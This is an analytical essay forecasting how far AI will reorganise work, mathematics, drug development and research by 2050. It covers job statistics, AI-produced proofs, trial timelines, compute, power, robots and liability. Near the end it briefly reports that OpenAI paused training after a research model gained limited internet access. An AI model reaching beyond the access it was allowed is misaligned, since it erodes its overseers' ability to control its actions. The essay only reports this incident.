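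AI is unlikely to have caused most of the shortfall in white-collar jobs. The decline began five months after the release of ChatGPT, when very few firms used AI. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and technology companies had hired far more people than usual during the pandemic. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at their old rate.

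Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey last winter, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had decreased it. This is evidence against a large effect, but it is not conclusive. A manager who doesn't replace a retiring employee may not think of that as an effect of AI, and each firm counts once, so a bank with 100,000 staff counts as much as a café. Anthropic also found that fewer young people were starting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, which suggests that any early effect would show up in hiring.

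Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more of their functions, and invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to have cut jobs because of it. Once the researchers allowed for this, the number of tasks workers used AI for made no significant difference. If this finding holds up, the small effects on employment in 2026 are a poor guide to what would happen if most firms reorganised.

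Labour's share of American income has also reached a low. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share was already falling decades before generative AI existed. The AI boom may have lowered it further even without replacing workers, because chipmakers earn large profits with relatively few employees. To blame automation, economists would need to see labour's share falling fastest in the industries that use AI most.

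### What could speed up reorganisation

AI has spread quickly partly because it needs little new equipment. Factory owners had to buy motors and wiring to switch to electricity, but office workers can open a chatbot on a computer they already have and tell it what to do in plain language. In several British industries, including manufacturing and retail, the most common way to adopt AI is to use free software. These advantages do much less to help a firm reorganise, when it has to decide who checks the AI's work, which jobs to merge and what to do with staff it no longer needs.

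AI can also do some of the work of installing itself, which could help firms adopt it. Lack of expertise is one of the most common barriers that British firms report. It held back about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 staff, while few firms mentioned regulation. An AI system that could plan and carry out its own installation would supply much of the missing expertise, but it would do less to ease the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor stress in medicine and other risky work.

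In the same survey, 41% of firms with at least ten staff reported no barriers to adopting AI, but only 35% used it, so at least some firms reported no barriers and still did not use it. Earlier ONS research found that difficulty in finding a use for AI was one of the most common obstacles. An owner who sees no use for AI will not adopt it sooner just because it has become easier to install, but might reconsider if a competitor has lower prices.

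Competition from new firms could matter a great deal, because they can organise their work around AI from the start. If such firms took 2% of older firms' remaining jobs each year, and no older firm ever reorganised, the new firms would have about 38% of jobs by 2050. At 3% a year, they would have 52%. Replacement alone could therefore put most of the workforce in firms built around AI by about 2050, but only if the new firms survived and kept growing, which most start-ups do not.

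Older firms would also react, as factory owners did once rivals had better buildings. Unlike those owners, they can redesign how they handle insurance claims or payroll without demolishing anything. But many processes involve several organisations. A supplier that lets AI handle its orders from start to finish still has to deal with customers who send scanned forms and expect someone to answer the telephone. Until enough of those customers change, the supplier has to pay to run the old process alongside the new one.

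## How far AI can take over scientific research

Scientific fields differ in how long a researcher must wait to learn whether an idea is right. A computer can check a finished proof within a day. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a doctor testing a heart drug has to wait years to see which patients have heart attacks. AI can shorten the thinking in all three cases, but in medical research most of the time is spent waiting, so the transformation of medicine could finish decades later than that of mathematics.

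### Mathematics in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, but had improved a related result. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November. He had guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

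The proof is 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. By the next day, dozens of people had run it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they confirmed the code runs without errors, proves the standard statement and not a similar-looking one, and is accepted by several independent checking programs. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. Human referees can take years to check a major proof, as Anthropic noted when it published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

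The Riemann proof was one of several by AI. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow, the subject of another Millennium Prize problem, occasionally break down and give infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of starting on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same 1970s conjecture about how hard certain algebraic calculations are. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

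OpenAI's October release is better evidence of how often AI succeeds, because it covers a large batch of problems, not only the famous ones. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about one in eleven. OpenAI published the results as 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

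About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Somebody has to check the remaining 400 or so another way. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a project on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog that invites specialists to repair the write-ups, which have incomplete citations and unclear proofs. Checking is therefore easy only when someone has translated the proof into code, though AI is also getting better at doing this translation.

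### How many mathematicians use AI

*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. That is an eightfold rise in the odds of a paper acknowledging AI, which would take about four years at the recent pace of adoption among American firms. By late November the share was about half, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

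Some of this increase comes from authors becoming more open about AI, not from using it more. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 new preprints in two areas of mathematics from one week in September and wrote to the authors. In 35% of the papers, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. Another 56% had no statement on AI, and 4% stated that the authors had not used it. The true share was therefore between 35% and 91%, depending on how many of the papers without a statement used AI for the mathematics. Springer has told De Bie's journal that it will require a statement with every submission by the end of the year, which should narrow that range.

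Abrishami found that only 6% of preprints in August credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Most of the rest presumably used it only to search for earlier results, check an argument or tidy the English.

### Proof without understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and the other medallists (2026) accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians really want.

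Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for advancing mathematics, because people could hardly do it without finding ideas that others could use. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, mathematicians cared less about the theorem than about the connection he had established between two distant parts of their subject. An AI can solve a problem without giving others ideas they can use if it produces a correct proof that nobody can follow.

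The Riemann proof, released two months after the statement, is a good test case. Two days after its release, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, that left thirteen steps without a written-out proof. Nobody doubts those steps, because the Lean code covers them, but people could not yet read the whole argument. Three days later, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original length, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too. So understanding may come months or years after the proof, perhaps with AI explaining much of it. The medallists' worry is more serious if companies move on to the next famous problem and nobody has time to explain the last one.

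A correct proof is enough for some purposes. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of the hypothesis would establish all of them, even if nobody understood why it is true.

A dispute at the California Institute of Technology shows how mathematics might adapt to AI. Students planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, and an open letter against it drew several thousand signatures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the two sides agreed that the teams would look for new proofs of old results instead. One candidate is a proof of more than 250 pages that filled an entire journal issue in 1963. There is less agreement about whether AI should get credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for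 people, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

Mathematics does not yet count as transformed, except perhaps by the loosest test. AI is close to being widely used in the field, and could be within a year or so. Mathematical work would count as reorganised if AI chose most of the problems or the lines of attack, and departments had changed whom they hire and what they train students to do. The 6% figure suggests that few groups work that way now, but the pace of progress in 2026 makes it plausible that most will by the early 2030s.

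Research counts as almost fully automated if human hours per checked result fall below 5% of their 2025 level. This definition is surprisingly easy to meet. Mathematics would meet it if AI companies published 20 checked theorems for every one that people produced, even if every mathematician worked exactly as before. A better test would count only results that other mathematicians use. Mathematicians are more worried about AI than these definitions suggest. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the warning "If we don’t adapt, there’s just no more math in 50 years."

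### One drug from target to approval

In most sciences, researchers cannot test an idea by running code. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that the physical parts of research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. Drug development is the clearest example, because companies and regulators keep records of how long each stage takes.

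To develop a drug that stops scars forming in the lungs, for example, researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. The table shows the stages after that, using industry averages from *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (Steven Paul and colleagues, 2010). The figures are old but still commonly cited.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
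| First hits | Chemists look for molecules that act on the target | 1 year | 20% |
| Hit to lead | They pick the most promising families of molecules | 1.5 years | 25% |
| Lead optimisation | They adjust the molecule so that it is potent and lasts in the body | 2 years | 15% |
| Preclinical tests | Animals receive the drug, mainly to check that it is safe | 1 year | 31% |
| Phase 1 trial | A few dozen people take it, to find a safe dose | 1.5 years | 46% |
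| Phase 2 trial | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | 2.5 years | 66% |
| Phase 3 trial | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | 2.5 years | 30% |
| Review | A regulator studies the evidence | 1.5 years | 9% |

The whole process takes 13.5 years, and about one project in 24 completes it. If AI produced a perfect molecule on the day researchers chose the target, but everything from the animal tests onwards stayed the same, the first three stages would no longer take 4.5 years. This would shorten the process by one-third, to nine years. A project that started in January 2027 would win approval at the start of 2036 instead of the middle of 2040.

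The time saved matters more when one drug builds on lessons from another. If the second project can start only after the first has finished, the two take 27 years at the old speed and would end in 2054. With instant discovery, they would take 18 years and end in 2045, which still leaves time for only two full rounds of learning before 2050.

AI could do more good by reducing failures. Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1 at the rates in the table, about 12 reach the market. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate, partly because the targets often turn out to matter little in people. If AI chose targets well enough to double the success rate in phase 2, about 23 of the 100 would reach the market. Each drug would take as long to develop as before, but patients would get almost twice as many new drugs. If AI made discovery cheap, companies could also test far more candidates, until they ran short of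 money, doctors or volunteers for trials.

Trial times are not fixed. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus. The companies ran stages in parallel, regulators reviewed results as they came in, and the disease was so common that a large trial could produce an answer within months. A trial of a drug meant to delay Alzheimer's disease by five years cannot produce an answer that fast.

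### AI-designed drugs and automated laboratories

By the end of 2025, the most advanced drug that could be called AI-designed was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics found it with software from Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning, and the Japanese company Takeda later bought it. In December 2025, Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials and that the company would apply for approval. Epoch AI had thought it unlikely that AI's contributions would lead to an approved drug by 2030. Whether zasocitinib proves that forecast wrong depends partly on whether simulation software counts as AI.

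Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring from Insilico Medicine, has a stronger claim to the label, because the company used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. Insilico went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months. The drug entered phase 1 in early 2022, and the company published its first results in patients in June 2025, by which time human trials had taken about twice as long as discovery. The 71 patients in that trial took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short for a disease that kills people over several years.

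AI-designed drugs also fail. In May 2025, Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, when longer treatment did not confirm promising early results. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of such drugs had passed phase 1 and about 40% had passed phase 2. If they succeeded in later stages at the usual rate, about 22 in 100 would reach the market instead of 12. But only about ten drugs had finished phase 2, so if two of the successful ones had failed, the phase 2 success rate would have been well below the industry average.

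Automation is less advanced in laboratory work than in desk work. In 2023, robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixed, heated and analysed powders under the direction of AI. Szymanski and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Although the robots had handled the powders competently, the software's analysis of the measurements was wrong.

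In early 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 small reactions and cut the cost of making one protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals. Both laboratories would pass one part of the test for reorganised work, because AI chooses most of their experiments. But they were built for experiments with many small, similar samples, which suit robots. Operating on a mouse or repairing an unreliable microscope is harder to automate.

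An automated laboratory can run 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a technician works, and can process many samples at once. But it can't speed up cells that take a week to grow, so ten such experiments, each depending on the last, would take ten weeks however many robots the laboratory had.

### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for very fast progress in biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei imagines an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought this AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Within five to ten years after it arrives, Amodei thought, it might produce the progress that human biologists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100 years.

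Amodei predicts that AI will make biology go about ten times as fast, not a hundred or a thousand, because he thinks several things limit how much intelligence can do and how quickly: experiments on cells and animals take time, data may be missing, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, people and their laws impose constraints, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

The argument for a factor of ten starts from Amodei's view that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology, and that the same few people often make several of them. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists first noticed the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use the system to edit genes. If a lack of talent and of connections between ideas delays such discoveries, millions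 of expert AIs should make them much sooner.

On trials, Amodei's reply is that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics support this up to a point. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group of a trial is:

patients per group = 16 ÷ d²

The effect size, d, is the drug's effect relative to the normal variation between patients. A trial of a weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs 25. Recruiting 50 patients is much quicker than recruiting 800, but each patient must still take the drug for just as long, and regulators would still want more patients to find rare side effects.

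The drug timetable suggests that Amodei's claim is too strong for approved treatments unless trials change as well. At 13.5 years each, 3.7 consecutive drug projects fit into fifty years. To fit them into ten, each would have to take 2.7 years, but phases 2 and 3 alone take five years. Amodei could answer that researchers learn from early trial data long before approval, and that most projects run in parallel. A tenfold speedup is easier to believe for discoveries than for approved medicines.

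If Amodei is right about the speed and the AI he describes exists by 2030, biology would finish half a century of progress sometime between 2035 and 2040. If that AI does not exist until 2045, the process would run past 2050.

### The argument that AI could slow science

Narayanan and Kapoor came close to the opposite conclusion in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). Researchers published about 500 times as many papers a year in 2015 as in 1900, yet by several measures science has not advanced any faster and may have slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. If more papers have not brought faster progress, an AI that helps scientists write papers faster could slow progress. They compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the tollbooth.

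They also worry that AI will let scientists predict things without understanding them. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could predict the planets' positions well by adding more circles to their model, and this success may have delayed a better theory. The other danger is that scientists will make errors when they use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan had compiled reports of more than 600 papers in 30 fields affected by the same mistake, which was testing a model on data that overlapped with the data used to build it.

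The paradox is a weaker argument than it seems. Science may have slowed because the easy discoveries are gone, in which case progress might have slowed even more without the extra papers. The paradox also concerns AI as a tool for people who already write too much, whereas Amodei is describing AI that does the whole job of a biologist. But the paradox does explain why a surge in papers would be poor evidence of a transformation. *Where is the acceleration of science? (2026)* distinguishes whether any field is producing far more research from whether each paper has more or better results, two questions that people tend to merge.

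So far, good evidence shows only that scientists have adopted AI quickly. *This Time Is Different (2026)* compares generative AI with two earlier waves, deep learning and language processing, across 4.8 million papers from 1950 to 2024. Generative AI spread faster and more evenly across fields. Its users also worked in smaller teams, whereas scientists using the earlier methods usually had to find a computer scientist to work with. Chatbots may be replacing some of those collaborators, but scientists who prefer small teams may also have been quicker to try them.

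Estimates of how many scientists use AI depend heavily on how use is measured. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reports a figure far above earlier estimates, based on papers published in a single month. Yet *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that only 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model. "Signs of AI help" can mean that AI rewrote a paragraph. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), a study of 227 million works, distinguishes more carefully between research that uses AI as a method and research that only mentions it. If the 90% figure is right, biomedicine already uses AI widely, at least for writing.

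Some evidence supports the fear that AI narrows science. Across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, researchers who used AI did better in their careers, but the range of topics shrank and other scientists engaged less with each other's follow-up work. AI works best where data is already plentiful, so it probably draws researchers towards established questions. A young chemist may benefit from choosing such a question even if chemistry would gain more from an unfashionable one. These patterns mostly reflect older AI tools that analyse data, and agents that can gather their own data might not have the same effect.

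AI may also help with peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from the Nature group of journals. An AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, against 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the problems that AI raised were ones that every human reviewer had missed. But AI reviewers repeated one another far more than people did, so a journal would gain less from adding a second AI reviewer.

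Drug trials cause a different kind of delay, which better reviewing will not remove. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could change their procedures. If such reforms cut the nine years in the earlier calculation to five, there could be four successive rounds of drugs before 2050 instead of two.

### Research with no answer to check

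Even in fields that need no laboratory, much of research is deciding which question is worth asking, what evidence would settle it, and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this by giving them the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, so that they could not find the answer online. The people who wrote the unpublished paper, who knew the subject well, then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

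One such question was about the personalities that language models can take on, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, rented chips and web access. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre". The other complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work.

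The two agents were good at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their weakness was judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests, then spent days polishing a negative result. They finished with more than half their credit unspent.

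The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind, which could have biased their judgments. Two papers are also a tiny sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the fault is less likely to lie in one model or one set of tools. Their team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who have long argued that AI's effects will be slow, but it published the reviews and agent logs so that others could challenge its conclusions.

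Newer tests had similar results. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question (2026)*, published in October, agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI models reviewed the papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. Both rated correctness well above originality. Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop, which has a lower standard than a main conference, while the other, stricter model recommended rejecting two. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own research. According to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, none did them as well as the organisation expects of an employee.

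These failures are compatible with the mathematics results, because a conjecture is precise and a computer can check the answer. They are also compatible with AI having greatly sped up research at Anthropic, if people there choose the direction and agents do the engineering.

Much therefore depends on whether developers can find a way to grade open-ended work. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, an AI reviewer read the agents' drafts about fifteen times and never accepted one. If such a reviewer can tell good research from bad, developers could train agents on its verdicts, much as they train them on mathematics problems. But both papers were poor, so we can't tell from these rejections whether the reviewer would accept a good paper or might simply reject everything. Testing it on papers of mixed quality would answer that question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer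 models.

Weaknesses like this have sometimes disappeared quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, said that larger models were not yet getting much better at proving a substantial new theorem without help. Within about a year, OpenAI's model was doing it from a single prompt.

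## What would have to happen for 2050 to be right

A forecast that AI will finish transforming business and science around 2050 could be too early or too late. The transformation could still be unfinished in 2070 if AI stalls or governments hold it back, or it could be complete by 2038 if AI spreads fast enough. Anyone who forecasts 2050 therefore needs to explain why the transformation would take another 24 years and why it wouldn't take longer.

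### Counting back from 2050

A rough estimate of when the transformation will finish is the year reliable AI arrives plus the number of years organisations then need to rebuild around it. "Reliable" here means that AI can do most of a firm's desk work without a person checking every result. The estimate counts as close to 2050 if it falls between 2045 and 2055.

| Reliable AI arrives | 10 years to reorganise | 20 years to reorganise | 30 years to reorganise |
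|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2038 (in time) | 2048 (in time, close) | 2058 (late) |
| 2035 | 2045 (in time, close) | 2055 (late, close) | 2065 (late) |
| 2040 | 2050 (in time, close) | 2060 (late) | 2070 (late) |

Four of the nine pairs finish by 2050 and four finish close to it, but only three meet both conditions. Those three differ enough that two people can agree on 2050 and still disagree about when AI will become reliable and how long firms will take to catch up. In one, AI is reliable by 2028 and firms take 20 years to catch up. In another, AI isn't reliable until 2040 and firms need only ten years.

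The AI Futures Project's forecasters would mostly choose the top row. Lifland and colleagues were less sure in August, however, when two of the three gave at least a 10% chance that even an automated coder would not arrive before 2050.

A 30-year reorganisation would take about as long as electric motors took to spread through American factories. Finishing in ten years would probably require AI to do much of its own installation, or new firms to replace many of the old ones. The schedule is slightly pessimistic, because firms start reorganising before their tools are perfect. If they had done five years of a 20-year reorganisation by the time AI became reliable in 2035, they would finish in 2050 rather than 2055.

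The 2050 date fits reorganised work best. Wide use is a safe forecast for 2050 but will probably come sooner. A quarter of American firms already use AI, and the share would take until 2050 to reach 90% only if adoption slowed to the pace at which electric motors spread. Near-full automation by 2050 would require everything in the table plus a very large number of robots.

### Computing power and the money for it

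Nobody knows how much computing the world's desk work would take, but a rough estimate is that machines would need an average of 500 gigawatts (GW) of electricity to do a billion desk jobs. This assumes that each job keeps one advanced AI chip busy for a quarter of the hours in a week, about as long as a person works. Such a chip draws roughly two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so each job would need half a kilowatt on average.

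Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips the main manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. The requirement is about 500 GW, 17 times as much, so power use would have to grow by about 12% a year to reach it by 2050. Demand from data centres as a whole is growing faster than that. The research company Gartner (2026) expects it to rise by 27% this year to 132 GW, and then by about 22% a year to 290 GW in 2030. If the power used for AI also grew by 22% a year, it would pass 500 GW in about 2040.

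The least certain figure in this calculation is the number of chips per job. If each job needed ten chips, the machines would need 5,000 GW, more than the average output of all the world's power stations today. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, while AI that runs for longer on each task would increase it.

Money looks like less of an obstacle than one might expect. At a rough cost of $40 billion per gigawatt, 500 GW of AI data centres would cost $20 trillion. If companies replaced everything after five years, they would spend $4 trillion a year to keep that capacity running. According to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* (2026), the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest 75% more in 2026, or at least $700 billion. The required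 $4 trillion is nearly six times that. But Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by about 30% a year. Seven years of that would close the gap without any rise in spending if buildings and power equipment got cheaper at the same rate. Seven years is optimistic because they probably won't.

The bigger financial risk is in the next few years, because companies have promised to spend money they have not yet earned. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in November, mostly for computing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so at that rate it would take 13 years to earn what it has promised to spend. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it just had, it would take two years, but that growth rate was down from 144% the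 quarter before.

Epoch AI projected in 2025 that, if trends continued, the computing cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion. The largest training runs would draw about 10 GW, compared with a little over 0.1 GW in 2025. It thought that developers' spending plans already supported the trend until 2028, but that for it to continue after that, investors would need to see AI revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

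### Electricity

Data centres use about 2% of the world's electricity. In the rough calculation above, AI alone would need about 14% of today's supply, which is not outlandish given 24 years and a growing supply. The share is expected to rise faster in America. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives a central estimate of 11.8%.

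Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) explains that gigawatt figures measure peak capacity, so they can overstate how much electricity data centres use. Gartner expects data centres to use 565 terawatt hours in 2026, an average of 64 GW, which is about half of the 132 GW that grids must be ready to supply.

Gartner thinks that the availability of power already limits AI capacity. Equipment and permits are both part of the problem. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak by 2027 as 65 households, and this will strain the supply of transformers. In November, the US Senate was considering a bill that would make it easier to plan long-distance power lines and would sharply limit the courts' power to review environmental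 decisions. The law professor Vladeck (2026), in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, called the grid reforms long overdue but argued that the next Congress should decide.

These delays last years, not decades. A power line that opens five years late could make a forecast for 2030 wrong but hardly affect one for 2050.

### Robots

The world is much further from having enough robots for near-full automation than from having enough computing power. Roughly half of the world's 3.6 billion workers do mainly physical work. If one capable robot, running day and night, could replace three of these physical workers, the world would need about 600 million robots.

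The world's factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. They were installing a little over half a million a year, and the total was growing by about 9% annually. At that rate there would be 44 million in 2050, about 7% of the 600 million required. Reaching 600 million would take growth of about 20% a year, and manufacturers would have to build about 100 million robots in 2050 alone, slightly more than the number of cars and lorries the world now makes each year.

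That calculation overstates what robots can do, because most of the 4.7 million weld, lift or paint in one fixed place, and few could clean a hospital ward. Companies shipped somewhat more than 10,000 human-shaped robots in 2025, but most of those couldn't clean a ward either. Even on the generous assumption that 20,000 capable robots are at work by the end of 2026, their number would have to grow by 54% a year for 24 years.

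Solar power is one of the fastest-growing industries on record, and its worldwide capacity grew by about 37% a year between 2000 and 2024. At that rate, 20,000 robots would become about 37 million by 2050. So near-full automation by then needs something close to the industrial explosion that Binder and Forethought describe, with the number of robots doubling more than once every two years. This explosion could still start in 2040 if 10 million capable robots existed by then, because six doublings in the next ten years would be enough.

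Expecting gradual progress is therefore a poor reason to expect near-full automation around 2050, because gradual progress would produce far too few robots. Explosive growth could easily produce enough before 2050, so for the date to be right, that growth would have to begin at about the right time, probably in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

### Reliability

AI that works unsupervised has to be right far more often than AI whose work somebody checks. In METR's tests in February, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. If it is equally likely to go wrong in any minute of a task, it would be 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take a person about a minute.

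To be 99.9% reliable over an eight-hour day, an AI would have to succeed half the time at tasks about 5,500 hours long, up from 12 hours, which is just under nine doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, that would take three years from February 2026, until early 2029. At a year per doubling, it would take until about the end of 2034. Those dates are close to the ones in the first two rows of the schedule.

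The calculation overstates how well AI would do in most workplaces, because METR's tasks are better defined than the work in a hospital, for example. Copies of a model also share its faults. A doctor who prescribes badly harms only his or her own patients, but a model with the same fault harms patients at every hospital that uses it, perhaps before anyone notices.

### Liability and licences

Somebody also has to pay when AI makes a harmful error. The cost of insuring a decision is roughly the chance of such an error multiplied by the average payout. If a doctor's check costs $20 and a harmful error costs $500,000, a hospital saves money by dropping the check only if doing so causes fewer than one extra harmful error in every 25,000 decisions. Few developers publish error rates that an insurer could use in this calculation.

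In medicine, regulators have begun with decisions that rarely go badly wrong. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the company took out malpractice insurance for the software. For near-full automation, AI would also need permission to diagnose patients and start treatment, and a decision in Utah doesn't bind the other 49 states.

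Law is at a similar stage. In 2025, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces. This arrangement allows for reorganised work, because one solicitor can be responsible for thousands of claims. Whether it allows near-full automation depends on how carefully the solicitor has to read each claim.

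Financial firms have let machines trade shares on their own for decades. A trading mistake loses money, and a firm can limit the loss in advance and repay it afterwards. Those limits still matter, because in 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes. Lending is harder to automate fully, because American lenders must give reasons when they refuse someone credit, and they may not be able to get accurate ones from a model.

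A bill before Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to third parties. Developers might respond by releasing models later, but a hospital might adopt AI sooner if it knew that the developer would pay for such harm. The law could therefore delay AI's transformation of business and science or bring it forward.

### The pauses of 2026

Until this year, deliberate slowdowns by AI companies were mostly hypothetical. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and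 has since resumed training.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei wanted time to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people intend. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if progress by January disappoints him. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

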